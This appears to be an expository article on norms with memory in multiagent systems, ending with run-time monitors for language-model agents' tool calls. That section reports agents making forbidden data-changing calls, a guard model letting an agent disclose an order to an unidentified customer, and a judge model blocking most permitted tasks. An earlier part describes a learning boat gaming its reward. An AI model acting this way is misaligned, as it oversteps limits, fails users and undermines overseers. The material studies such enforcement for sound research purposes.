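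| order | run no experiment before ethical approval | whether approval has come |
| once a day | greet people only the first time you meet them each day | whether you have already met today |
| deadline | pay the cleaner within 30 steps | how many steps have passed |
| change of regime | follow stricter rules after a cyber-attack | whether there has been an attack |

The examples of counting, order and greetings come from Alechina and colleagues, who argue that we cannot generally expect the state of the environment to record everything that has happened. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* gives a general form of turn-taking, in which a norm may, for fairness, allow an agent an action now because it forbade that agent the same action earlier. A static norm cannot contain such a rule, because the rule depends on the norm's own past decisions, which the state of the environment may not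 record.

When an objective involves counting, a static norm can sometimes meet it, but only by forbidding far more than necessary. Alechina and colleagues give an example in which one agent can ask another to work, and the objective is that any work is followed by two moments of rest in a row. When nobody asks, the environment is in a resting state, which is the same after one moment of rest as after two. To guarantee the second moment of rest, a static norm has to forbid all requests in the resting state, so the agent could never be asked to work again after the first job. A norm that counts the moments of rest can allow requests again after the second.

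The greeting rule also requires a count, since it allows one greeting per person, but the count must reset every morning. The limit on support requests is similar, except that the designer chooses the period. Rules about order are simpler because they depend only on whether one particular event has occurred. For example, the prohibition ends permanently once the approval has been given.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies how agents can learn two kinds of norm. A prohibition, such as "Don't empty the apple orchard", forbids certain effects at all times, so a single step shows whether an agent has broken it. An obligation, such as paying the cleaner within 30 steps, requires the agent to reach a goal in time, and only the history of those steps shows whether it did. A norm that only forbids actions could enforce the payment by forbidding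 every other action at the last step when paying is still possible, but it would need a way to identify that step.

Huang and colleagues introduce their paper with examples of regime change. They write that a society has different norms in peacetime and in wartime, and that a multiagent system may need different norms at different levels of cyber-attack. On their own, these are the weakest examples in the table, because a static norm can use war or an attack as a condition if the state shows that one is under way. Memory is needed when the regime is supposed to outlast the event that triggered it. For example, a network may look exactly the same on a quiet day after an attack as on a quiet day before it, but an administrator may well want stricter rules on the day after.

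In many practical rules, one event switches a prohibition on and another switches it off. Alechina and colleagues give the example of an agent that must not move between the start and the end of some procedure. Halfway through the procedure, the surroundings may look the same as they did before it began. Alechina and colleagues also describe a 2009 format for such rules, by Tinnemeier and colleagues, which specifies the condition that brings the prohibition into force, what it prohibits, the deadline at which it lapses and the sanction for breaking it.

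Whether a static norm can express these rules depends on what the designer includes in the description of the environment. If the state records the ethics committee's decision, a static norm can forbid experiments in every state without an approval. The same would work for a count of support requests or a list of the people one has met today, though somebody would have to add that information to the state and keep it up to date.

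## How does a norm that keeps its own memory work?

Huang and colleagues store that information in the norm instead of in the environment. Their *dynamic normative system* has its own memory states, and what it forbids depends on the states of both the environment and the memory. In the market with one producer and two consumers, the memory only has to record whose turn it is.

### The four parts of a dynamic norm

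A dynamic norm consists of four things, written (*Q*, *δ*ₙ, *δ*ᵤ, *q*₀):

- *Q* is the set of *normative states*, the possible contents of the memory.
- *δ*ₙ: *S* × *Q* → 𝒫(*Act*) gives the set of joint actions that the norm forbids in each combination of environment state and normative state.
- *δ*ᵤ: *Q* × *S* → *Q* updates the memory. It takes the old normative state and the environment state that the system has just reached, and gives the new normative state.
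- *q*₀ is the normative state at the start.

As with static norms, the set of forbidden joint actions may never contain every available one.

If *Q* has only one member, the memory never changes and *δ*ₙ depends only on the environment state. *δ*ₙ is then the same as the function *δ*: *S* → 𝒫(*Act*) that describes a static norm. A static norm is therefore a dynamic norm with a single normative state, so dynamic norms can achieve everything that static norms can.

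The joint action is not an input to *δ*ᵤ, so the memory can only record information contained in the environment states. If two joint actions lead to the same next state, the memory cannot record which one the agents took.

### Running the norm and the environment together

To check whether a norm meets its objective, Huang and colleagues combine it with the environment into a single system, called the *product*. Its states are pairs (*s*, *q*) of an environment state and a normative state. It can pass from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) if both of these hold:

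- Some joint action leads from *s* to *s′*, and *δ*ₙ(*s*, *q*) does not contain it.
- *q′* = *δ*ᵤ(*q*, *s′*).

At each step, the agents choose a legal joint action, the environment changes, and then the memory changes to match. The next prohibitions apply only after that. A joint action may have several outcomes in the environment, but the memory adds no further uncertainty, because *δ*ᵤ always gives exactly one new normative state.

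The basic statements true of a pair (*s*, *q*) are those true of *s*. An objective therefore doesn't refer to the norm's memory, so the designer can test the formulas *φ*₁ ("service always possible") and *φ*₂ ("service inevitable") on the product without rewriting them.

### Taking turns

In the market, let *Q* = {1, 2}, where the number identifies the consumer whose turn it is, and let consumer 1 have the first turn. The norm forbids nothing in the asking step, but in the serving step it forbids every action that leaves out the consumer whose turn it is. The turn passes to the other consumer whenever the market enters an asking step and stays the same when it enters a serving step.

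| Step | Environment state | Turn | The norm forbids | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody has asked yet | 1 | nothing | both consumers ask |
| 1 | both waiting | 1 | serving consumer 2 | the producer serves consumer 1 |
| 2 | only 2 waiting | 2 | nothing | consumer 1 asks again |
| 3 | both waiting | 2 | serving consumer 1 | the producer serves consumer 2 |
| 4 | only 1 waiting | 1 | nothing | consumer 2 asks again |
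| 5 | both waiting | 1 | serving consumer 2 | as in step 1 |

The environment state is the same in steps 1 and 3, but the prohibition is reversed, which is impossible under a static norm. In the product, the two steps have different states, (both waiting, 1) and (both waiting, 2).

The four environment states and two normative states make eight pairs, of which the market reaches only five. Each of the five has a single successor, so there is only one path, along which each consumer gets an item every second round. Both *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are true. The norm also guarantees that the producer meets every request within three steps of its arrival, which *φ*₂ does not require.

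Under this norm, however, the producer no longer has any choice. A less restrictive norm could forbid the producer only from serving the same consumer three times in a row. That would still make *φ*₂ true, but it takes four normative states instead of two, because the norm must keep track of who got the last item and whether the same consumer also got the one before.

In the market above, the turn must change once per round rather than at every step. A round has two steps, so if the turn changed at every step, it would be back at the same consumer each time the producer came to serve, and the other consumer would never be served. Alechina and colleagues give a simplified version of this norm in which the turn does change at every step, which suits producers that serve at every step.

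### When the turn falls to someone who has not asked

Huang and colleagues define the turn-taking norm for any number of producers and consumers. Each producer has its own turn number, which goes up by one every round and returns to 1 after the last consumer. With *n* producers and *m* consumers, there are *mⁿ* normative states.

The example has two producers, each making one item per round, and three consumers. Consumer 1 needs an item from producer 1, consumer 2 needs one from producer 2, and consumer 3 needs one from each but asks for them one at a time. In the first round, consumer 1 has the turn at producer 1 and consumer 2 has the turn at producer 2. Both have asked for their items, so the producers serve them.

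In the second round the norm breaks down. It is now consumer 2's turn at producer 1, but consumer 2 never asks producer 1 for anything. It is consumer 3's turn at producer 2, but consumer 3 is still waiting for producer 1. A producer can serve only consumers that have asked it, and the rule forbids any action that leaves out the consumer whose turn it is. Everything the producers can do is therefore illegal, and the system has no next state, which the definition of a dynamic norm does not allow. The rule is the same in the preprint and in the conference version by Huang and colleagues, so the problem isn't an error in only one of them.

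Adding one clause repairs it: a producer may not leave out the consumer whose turn it is *if that consumer has an open request with that producer*. Otherwise the producer may serve any waiting consumer. A request stays open until the producer meets it, and each consumer gets a turn once every *m* rounds, so no request waits more than *m* rounds. *φ*₂ is then true for any number of producers and consumers.

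With one producer and two consumers, the clause makes no difference because both consumers have always asked by the time the producer serves. The contrast with static norms therefore doesn't depend on this repair.

### First come, first served

Huang and colleagues also describe a second norm, in which each producer has an initially empty queue instead of a turn number. They leave out the details of the two functions, but these could work like this. When requests arrive, *δ*ᵤ adds each new consumer to the end of the requested producer's queue, in numerical order if several ask at once. The norm then forbids the producer to pass over the consumers at the front. After those consumers have received their items, *δ*ᵤ removes them from the queue.

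In the market with two consumers, the queue cycles through 1–2, 2, 2–1 and 1. The producer serves the consumers in the same order as under turn-taking.

The two norms differ when consumers ask at different times. Under turn-taking, a consumer that has just asked can go ahead of one that has waited several rounds, because its turn has come. This cannot happen under the queue norm, which also needs no extra clause because a queue contains only consumers that have asked.

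A queue takes far more memory than turn-taking. With one producer and ten consumers, turn-taking has ten normative states. The queue norm needs one for every ordered list of up to ten different consumers, including the empty list, for a total of 9,864,101 states.

### Norms as Mealy machines

Alechina and colleagues define a dynamic norm as a *Mealy machine*, a standard model of a device with a finite memory. At each step, the machine's input and internal state together determine its output and its next internal state. For a norm, the input is the environment state, the output is a set of prohibitions, and the internal states are the normative states.

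*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) had already used this definition. In one of its examples, two agents in a network exchange files through a server. Each agent decides when to upload, and the system downloads each bit one step later. Two simultaneous downloads overload the system. Perelli's norm bars one agent from uploading at odd steps and the other at even steps, so the downloads never coincide and both agents can keep exchanging files forever.

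Alechina and colleagues write illegal(*q*, *π*) for the set of prohibitions in normative state *q* and environment state *π*, and *η*(*q*, *π*) for the next normative state. These functions are nearly the same as *δ*ₙ and *δ*ᵤ, but they differ in what the norm can forbid and in when the memory changes.

Each prohibition pairs one action with one agent, such as (go, vehicle 2), so a norm of this kind cannot forbid two vehicles to go together while leaving each free to go alone. Alechina and colleagues chose this form deliberately. They report that forbidding only the combination caused problems in earlier work by Bulling and Dastani, because each agent's own action remained available even though the agents could not all take theirs together.

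The two definitions also differ in when the memory changes. In the definition by Huang and colleagues, the environment state just reached changes the memory before the prohibitions for that state apply. In the Mealy machine, it changes the memory afterwards, so an event affects the normative state one step later.

A norm can fail if its memory changes one step late. For the example where any work must be followed by two moments of rest, Alechina and colleagues propose a norm with three states. Work moves the norm from *q*₀ to *q*₁, a moment of rest moves it to *q*₂, and another returns it to *q*₀. The norm forbids requests for work in *q*₁ and *q*₂. If the memory changes first, this gives exactly two moments of rest. But by the paper's definition, the norm is still in *q*₀ while the first job is under way, so the other agent can immediately request more work, and a second job follows the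 first without any rest.

The remedy is to make the prohibition depend on the environment state too, so that the norm forbids requests in *q*₀ whenever work is under way. The norm then needs only two states. Work moves it from *q*₀ to *q*₁, where it forbids requests for one more moment before returning to *q*₀.

For norms that forbid individual actions, a designer can translate either definition into the other if the system has a single starting state. To turn a norm in Huang and colleagues' form into a Mealy machine, the designer defines illegal(*q*, *π*) as whatever the norm forbids in *π* after *π* has updated *q*, and adds one normative state for the start. Translating a Mealy machine into their form requires the memory to hold the latest environment state as well as the normative state.

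### A traffic light, a counter and a deadline

A traffic light is one of the simplest Mealy machines. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* builds one for the crossing where vehicle 1 shuttles between north and south and vehicle 2 between east and west. It has two normative states, which alternate at every step whatever the vehicles do. In *q*₁ vehicle 2 may not go, and in *q*₂ vehicle 1 may not go. Suppose vehicle 1 goes whenever it may and vehicle 2 never moves:

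| Step | Positions | Normative state | Who may not go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, east | *q*₁ | vehicle 2 |
| 1 | south, east | *q*₂ | vehicle 1 |
| 2 | south, east | *q*₁ | vehicle 2 |
| 3 | north, east | *q*₂ | vehicle 1 |

The positions are the same at steps 1 and 2, but the prohibitions are different. Vehicle 1 now has a plan that always works, going in *q*₁ and waiting in *q*₂. It needs no memory of its own as long as its driver can see the light. But it has to wait at every other step even though vehicle 2 never moves, because this machine changes state at every step regardless of its input.

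Alechina and colleagues describe a counter whose state depends on its input. It forbids agent *j* to take action *a* after statement *p* has been true twice. The norm starts in *q*₀, moves to *q*₁ after the first moment when *p* is true and to *q*₂ after the second, and then stays there. The action is forbidden only in *q*₂. If *p* is true at moments 2 and 4, the normative states at moments 1 to 5 are *q*₀, *q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₁ and *q*₂, so agent *j* can take the action at moment 4 but not from moment 5 on.

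In the same way, a norm that acts after *n* occurrences needs *n* + 1 states. It counts each time step at which *p* holds, so if *p* means that an alarm is ringing, a single alarm that rings for two steps triggers the prohibition. To count separate alarms, the norm needs a fourth state for when the first alarm is still ringing.

Counting within a fixed period takes more memory, because the norm also has to track the time. Suppose an agent may make three support requests a day and each step lasts an hour. The norm needs four values for the count and 24 for the hour, which makes 96 normative states. If the environment state already includes a clock, the norm needs only the four states for the count.

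The third machine forbids agent *j* to move while a procedure is running. It has two states. In *q*₁ the norm forbids nothing, and the start of the procedure moves it to *q*₂, where it forbids *j* to move. Alechina and colleagues don't specify the transition back to *q*₁, but the description implies that the end of the procedure triggers it. The machine works only if one procedure runs at a time. If two overlap, the prohibition lapses as soon as either one ends, so a norm for overlapping procedures would have to count how many are running.

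### Conditional prohibitions with deadlines

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, use the format of Tinnemeier and colleagues for rules with a start and an end. They write a *conditional prohibition* as (*c*, P(*φ*), *d*, *s*), where *c* is a condition, *φ* describes the forbidden states, *d* is a deadline and *s* is a sanction. Once *c* has been true, the prohibition stays in force until *d* is true, even if *c* stops being true. An agent violates it by bringing about *φ* before the deadline. The designer can make the rule impossible to break by using a special sanction that removes every path containing a violation.

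Whether a state violates such a rule depends on whether *c* was true earlier and whether the deadline has passed since. Paths that differ on these points may lead to the same state, so one cannot identify a violation from the state alone. The paper therefore evaluates these norms on whole paths.

Alechina and colleagues point out that unbreakable conditional prohibitions are a special case of dynamic norms. To express one as a dynamic norm, the designer only has to replace the ban on a kind of state with a ban on the actions that lead to it. The norm's memory then records only whether the prohibition is in force.

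Definitions differ on whether the prohibition still applies in the deadline state. Suppose a robot must stay out of a corridor until a procedure ends, and it enters at the moment the procedure ends. This is not a violation under the definition in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, because the deadline has arrived. It is a violation under the definition that Dell'Anna and colleagues use, because only a deadline before that moment would have lifted the prohibition. A designer who copies a rule from one system to another could therefore change what it forbids.

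The format is also less expressive than a Mealy machine. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that no conditional norm can allow the history *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and rule out *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃. A prohibition can't do this because any violation in the longer history also occurs in the shorter one. If the violation involves only the two occurrences of *s*₁, then *s*₁ both triggers the prohibition and breaks it, so a single *s*₁ is enough. If it involves *s*₁ and a later state, it can start from the second *s*₁, and the rest of the longer history from that point is the same as the shorter one. For example, a norm that counts can allow a van one minute in a loading bay and penalise two, but a conditional prohibition can't if the van looks the same in both minutes.

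### Several norms at once

A city has traffic laws, hygiene rules and many other norms in force at once. Alechina and colleagues model this by giving each norm its own normative state and its own two functions. At every step, all the norms receive the same environment state but not each other's normative states. An agent may take an action only if it is physically able to and no norm forbids the action.

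One can also treat several norms as a single norm, with one normative state for each combination of their states. The traffic light, the counter and the start-and-end rule have two, three and two states, so together they form a norm with twelve. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten norms with two states each, so writing the norms separately is much shorter.

Adding a norm can only take options away. If one norm forbids everyone to drive faster than 20 miles per hour, no further norm can let ambulances do so. The exception has to be part of the speed limit. This is possible because each prohibition applies to a specific agent, so the limit can cover every vehicle except ambulances.

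Norms that are harmless on their own can also combine to forbid every action an agent has, for instance if one forbids a driver to go and another forbids the same driver to wait. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* avoids this by giving every agent a do-nothing action that no norm may forbid. If roadworks bar vehicle 1 from the crossing while the light bars vehicle 2, both wait.

No norm can force an agent to act if doing nothing is always legal. The turn-taking norm works because the producer in Huang and colleagues' market has to serve someone whenever there are requests. If the producer could stay idle, it could do so forever, and no norm, with or without memory, would make *φ*₂ true. So the objective for the traffic light requires only that vehicle 1 be able to travel back and forth safely, not that it do so.

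## Could a fuller description of the state do the same job?

Drivers usually think of a traffic light as a lamp beside the road rather than as a norm's memory, so for them the rule "stop at red" depends only on what they can see now. If the light is part of the environment, the norm for the two shuttling vehicles is static. More generally, any dynamic norm with finitely many normative states becomes static if a designer writes its memory into the environment state. One might therefore object that the distinction between static and dynamic norms only reflects how somebody chose to describe the state.

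### Moving the memory into the environment

The objection is formally right, and the product system of Huang and colleagues already contains the proof. Treat the product's pairs (*s*, *q*) as the states of a new environment, in which *q* changes exactly as *δ*ᵤ would change it, and define

*δ′*((*s*, *q*)) = *δ*ₙ(*s*, *q*).

The function *δ′* depends only on the current state of the new environment, so it is a static norm. It forbids the same joint actions at the same moments, so it leaves the same paths. Objectives mention only facts about *s*, so every CTL formula keeps its truth value.

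For the two shuttling vehicles, everything depends on whether the light counts as part of the surroundings.

| What the environment state includes | States without a crash | The rule | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vehicles' positions | 4 | vehicle 2 may not go at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and vehicle 1 may not go at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on | dynamic |
| the positions and the light | 8 | (go, "your light is red") | static |

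Adding the light to the state description splits the state "south, east" into two, one where vehicle 1 has a red light and one where vehicle 2 does. Each new state has its own fixed prohibition. The vehicles can make the same journeys under either description.

The objection does not refute Proposition 1, because the proposition concerns a given environment. In the market as Huang and colleagues define it, no static norm guarantees that the producer serves both consumers. Adding a sign that shows whose turn it is would create a different system, in which a static norm succeeds. But the objection does show that any claim about what static norms can achieve has to specify what the state contains.

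Enlarging the state can also go too far. If the state contained the entire history, no state would ever recur. Every rule about the past would also be static, so the term "static" would no longer exclude anything.

### Traffic Law 2 and the past

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint by a condition on the current state, but clauses 4 and 5 of their Traffic Law 2 depend on what happened earlier.

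Clause 4 gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. When two robots are waiting at a junction, their positions are the same whichever one arrived first, so their positions don't determine which may go.

Clause 5 limits a robot to *k* turns between lanes. A robot that has used all its turns can have the same position and heading as one that has not.

The wait inside the block (clause 6) also needs a timer. It lasts 2*n* + *ckm* time units, which is 245 for ten robots on a 100 by 100 grid if *c* = 1.5 and *k* = 3. The grid can look the same after 100 units as after 245, but the robot is allowed to drive on only after 245.

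These clauses fit the formal definition only if a robot's state includes, besides its position, who reached the junction first, how many turns the robot has made and how long it has waited. The definition allows this because it accepts any set of states. So the objector can point out that the best-known static laws already relied on memory stored in the state. But a grid of squares doesn't record who arrived first, so somebody has to add it. The robot's own programmer can add the turn counter and the timer, since no other robot needs them. The order of arrival concerns two robots, so both programs have to record the same order.

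### Who writes the record?

The main reply to the objection is that environments do not in general record their own history, a point Alechina and colleagues make about support requests and ethical approval. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party, where each guest may have at most one of each. The robot has the locations of the guests and the food, but nothing in the room shows whom it has already served.

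A designer who wants the environment to hold this information must be able to change the environment. A city can put up a traffic light, but a company whose software books flights through an airline's website cannot add a field to the airline's database.

The memory may also be very large. Huang and colleagues show that a norm may need exponentially many normative states in the worst case. At a party with four guests, the robot's rule depends on eight yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 256 ways. With twenty guests, there are 40 facts and about a trillion combinations. That number is a problem for a method that lists every state, but much less of one for the robot, which can store the 40 facts in five bytes. The size of the memory is also no reason to prefer a dynamic norm, because the product has the same number of states wherever the memory is kept.

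A more practical difficulty is keeping the record up to date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a failure with two software agents that transfer money from different accounts of the same team. Suppose the team may spend $1,000 a day and has spent $700, and each agent asks to transfer $200. Either transfer alone is within the limit, but if the system checks both before recording either, it will approve both and the team will have spent $1,100. Including the amount spent today in the state therefore works only if the system updates that amount as part of approving each transfer.

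The agents may need to see the record too, as the drivers at the crossing need to see the light.

So the objection changes where the memory is, but the designer still has the same work to do. Whoever installs a traffic light has to decide which colours it can show (*Q*), when it changes (*δ*ᵤ) and which colour it starts with (*q*₀).

### Monitors that read the history

A monitor running alongside the system can keep the record without changing the environment. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) defines a *guard* as a function that takes the finite run so far and returns the states that may come next. A guard can use the whole run, whereas a dynamic norm uses only a summary of it, namely the current environment state and normative state.

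A guard should remove every run that breaks the norm, keep every run that complies, and always leave the system some way to continue. To do this, it may have to look ahead as well as back. Suppose a statement *p* must always be true, and the system starts in a state with two exits. One leads through two states where *p* is true to a third where it is false. The other leads to states where *p* remains true forever. The guard has to close the first exit at the start, while *p* is still true, which requires looking three steps ahead. A guard that looks only two steps ahead detects no violation and leaves the exit open. One step later it detects the violation, but by then the system has no other way to continue.

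The designer can enforce an objective of the form "always *p*" without using the history. They can work out in polynomial time which states make a violation unavoidable, and forbid every step into them. This rule is static and removes only runs that would have violated the objective.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues state the same result for a wider class of objectives, which can also mention the next few steps. But the rule that two moments of rest must follow any work is a counterexample in that class. The agents can always rest next, so they can always avoid a violation, and the list of forbidden states is empty. A guard with an empty list forbids nothing, so the agents can break the rule by working again immediately after the first job.

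Objectives without a deadline cause another difficulty, because no guard can remove exactly the runs that violate them. Suppose an agent may stay where it is for as long as it likes but must leave eventually. A guard that always allows one more step lets the agent stay forever, while a guard that sets a limit also forbids longer stays that would have ended. The market objective *φ*₂ has no deadline either, so any norm that guarantees service, including turn-taking, also forbids some sequences in which the producer would eventually have served everyone.

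### Learning under rules about the past

Rules that depend on past events can mislead an agent that uses *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and learning which ones bring the most reward in each state. The usual theory assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the available actions, their likely results and their rewards depend only on the current state.

The party robot violates this assumption if it sees only the room. It gets a reward for each delivery. When it is holding a snack next to a guest, it can serve the snack only if that guest hasn't already had one. The robot cannot distinguish the two cases, so it learns one value that averages over both. It may then keep returning to the nearest guest, even after that guest has had a snack.

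Varricchione and colleagues use an *action mask*, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. For each action, the designer writes a condition in a temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. Its basic operators are "yesterday" (true one step ago) and "since" (one statement has been true ever since another was), which can be used to define "once" (true now or earlier). For example, if a valve must stay open for at least three seconds, the mask allows closing it only if it is open now and was also open one and two seconds ago.

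To update a condition, the mask needs only the present facts and whether each part of the condition was true one step earlier, not the whole history. Varricchione and colleagues prove that adding these truth values to the learner's state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. The best policy the learner can then find is as good as any policy that obeys the mask, including policies that use the full history. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the conditions, but the number of yes-or-no features the learner reads grows only linearly.

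This remedy uses the objector's construction. The room does not change, but the mask keeps the record and gives the learner a fuller description of the state.

Telling the learner which actions it may take now isn't always enough. *VAM* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in chess, adds the current set of permitted actions to the state and assumes that the next set depends only on the state, the action and the current set. That would work for the traffic light, because the permitted actions reveal the normative state, but not for the norm that forbids an action after *p* has been true twice. That norm forbids nothing until then, so the learner could not tell whether *p* had been true once or not at all.

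Varricchione and colleagues tested the party robot on a 5 by 5 grid with four guests, some of them children who may not have alcohol. They compared the masked robot with one that could break the rules but got extra reward for obeying them. Over ten training runs, the masked robot earned more reward and learned to complete all four deliveries sooner. The other robot broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, whereas the mask makes violations impossible.

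In a second test, a boat on a circular course gets 3 points whenever it reaches one of four checkpoints in the clockwise direction, and loses 1 point per step. By moving off a checkpoint and back onto it, the boat gains 1 point every two steps without completing a lap. An unmasked learner did this and made as many moves anticlockwise as clockwise. The mask allowed each move only if the last checkpoint the boat had passed was a suitable one, such as the eastern or southern checkpoint for a move west. The masked learner sailed full laps.

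Only the party example shows that memory is needed. If the mask can depend on which square the boat is on, a static rule that allows only the clockwise move from each square would also keep the boat doing laps.

### Tool calls in the right order

Agents built on language models act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a single proposed call from checks that relate a call to earlier ones. Cedar, a language for access rules, supports the single-call kind. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as stateless by design and notes that this limits its use for tasks in which the order of actions matters. Developers often combine Cedar with a store of current data. This store could in principle hold the fuller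 state that the objector proposes, but a program would have to record each completed step there.

Other languages refer to the history directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that lets a shop's customer-service agent look up an order only if an earlier tool call successfully identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The rule needs both the history, which shows whether the agent made that call, and the shop's database, which shows who owns the order. In the paper's test, a guard that used a language model to judge compliance with the written policy let an agent disclose an order to a customer it had not identified.

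Similar languages followed in 2026. *AgentLTL* (2026) has expressions for "before", "after" and the number of calls. *VIGIL* (2026) extends access rules from a single request to the whole run, but it only flags violations. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn each rule into a finite automaton, much like a dynamic norm. They store counts, such as the number of refunds so far, in the session's state, which keeps the automaton finite. Such a count could have been part of the norm's memory instead, so the boundary between norm and state is a matter of convenience here.

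Xiao and colleagues tested their system on 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven domains. The operating procedure permitted some of the tasks but not others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| automata that track the history | 90% | 98% |

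These figures don't isolate the value of memory, because the second model did badly by blocking too much, not by missing violations that can only be detected from the history.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of violation. Its monitor checks every call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules can use "previous", "once" and "since", much like the conditions in an action mask, and can limit these operators to certain events, such as those that concern one order. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up a flight before cancelling it.

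Because the monitor keeps the history itself, an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. The monitor also records an approved call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a one-off operation while the first attempt's result is still unknown.

The test simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and used 45 rules and five fairly small models. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was used. Of the 1,702 calls the monitor stopped, 411 (24%) were valid in the current state but came before a required step, usually identifying the customer or reading the relevant record.

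A check against the current state alone would have let these calls through unless they also broke another rule. The monitor stopped 164 of the 411 only because of two rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the test's own policy. However, it also stopped 338 calls that would have changed data without the customer's confirmation. Sankar and colleagues classify these calls as lacking authority, but whether a customer has confirmed something is also a fact about the past.

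The agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the monitor and 68.9% when the monitor only refused forbidden calls. When it also told them which rule they had broken and how to comply, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the monitor.

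## How hard is it to find a norm with memory, and how much memory is enough?

People designed the turn-taking norm, the traffic light and the counter by hand. In *norm synthesis*, a computer decides whether some norm makes a system meet its objective and, if so, constructs one. The decision problem is NP-complete for static norms and CTL objectives. A static norm is a table with one row for each environment state, so a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the table and check the objective in polynomial time.

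A dynamic norm may have any number of normative states, so there is no obvious limit to the size of the table a computer would have to guess. Without a limit, a computer could search forever without establishing that no norm exists. Huang and colleagues prove that there is a limit, and that norm synthesis for dynamic norms and CTL objectives is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^p(*n*), where *n* is the size of the problem and p is some polynomial. No polynomial-time method can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem, but whether one can solve NP-complete problems is still an open question.

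### Pruning an infinite tree

The proof that exponential time is enough starts by unfolding the system into an infinite tree. The root is the starting state, and the children of each node are the states that can come next. In the market with one producer and two consumers, the state "both waiting" appears in this tree once for each history that leads to it.

A norm prunes the tree by removing the children that can be reached only through forbidden actions. A static norm must prune the same way at every node with the same environment state, while a dynamic norm can prune differently at each node.

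Huang and colleagues then use *tree automata*, which are finite machines that read an infinite tree from the root downwards and either accept or reject it. The method has four steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts every tree that pruning can produce from the system, as long as each remaining node keeps at least one child.
2. Build an automaton that accepts every tree in which the objective *φ* is true. Its size is of the order of 2^(*k*·|*φ*|), where *k* is the largest number of children of any node and |*φ*| is the number of operators in the formula.
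3. Combine the two into an automaton that accepts only the trees that both accept.
4. Test whether the combined automaton accepts any tree at all. This takes time proportional to the square of its size, so the whole method takes exponential time.

The printed proof needs two small corrections, neither of which affects the bound. First, it builds the second automaton for ¬*φ* and tests whether the combination accepts nothing. This determines whether every pruning satisfies *φ*, but the proof needs to determine whether some pruning does. Second, it lets the first automaton cut off any child separately, but a norm that forbids a joint action with several outcomes removes all those outcomes together.

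*Quantified CTL* (2014) also supports the result. It extends CTL with the phrase "there is a way of labelling the tree's nodes such that". A norm amounts to a labelling that marks which nodes to keep, and checking a CTL formula preceded by one block of such phrases is also EXPTIME-complete.

The method also gives an upper bound on the memory a norm needs. If an automaton of this kind accepts at least one tree, it accepts one that can be generated by a finite machine with no more states than the automaton. The machine's states can serve as normative states, so an exponential number is always enough. In the market, the objective *φ*₂ ("service inevitable") has seven operators and no state has more than two successors, so the bound is on the order of 2¹⁴, or 16,384 normative states, although the turn-taking norm needs only two.

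### A tape that only the norm records

Other systems need exponentially many normative states. Huang and colleagues prove that norm synthesis is EXPTIME-hard by translating another hard problem into it, and the translation shows why a norm may need so much memory.

The other problem is deciding whether a certain kind of *Turing machine* accepts when it starts with a blank tape. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The proof uses an *alternating* machine, which accepts in some states if at least one possible move succeeds, and in others only if all of them do. Its tape has *m* cells, where *m* is the size of the machine's description. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for such machines.

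The translation produces a system with a single agent. The environment state contains the machine's internal state, the position of its head and, at some steps, one symbol, but never the whole tape. Each move of the machine takes three steps:

1. The agent names the symbol under the head. It can name any symbol, including a wrong one.
2. The machine moves as if the named symbol were there. If one successful move is enough, the agent picks the move. If all moves must succeed, the environment picks it.
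3. The system passes to the machine's new internal state and head position.

The objective requires that each cell read as blank until the machine writes in it, and afterwards as the last symbol written there. It also requires that every path reach acceptance. A norm can achieve this only by forbidding the agent from naming wrong symbols and choosing bad moves. It cannot restrict the environment's choices, because they are all outcomes of the same action. A suitable norm therefore exists exactly when the machine accepts.

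The machine's head may return to a cell in the same internal state as before, after the symbol there has changed. The environment state is the same both times, but the agent should name a different symbol. A static norm would have to forbid the same symbols both times, so the norm needs its own record of the tape. By the paper's measure, a machine with four internal states and two symbols gets 128 cells. The environment then has 132,608 states, but the tape can have 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) different contents.

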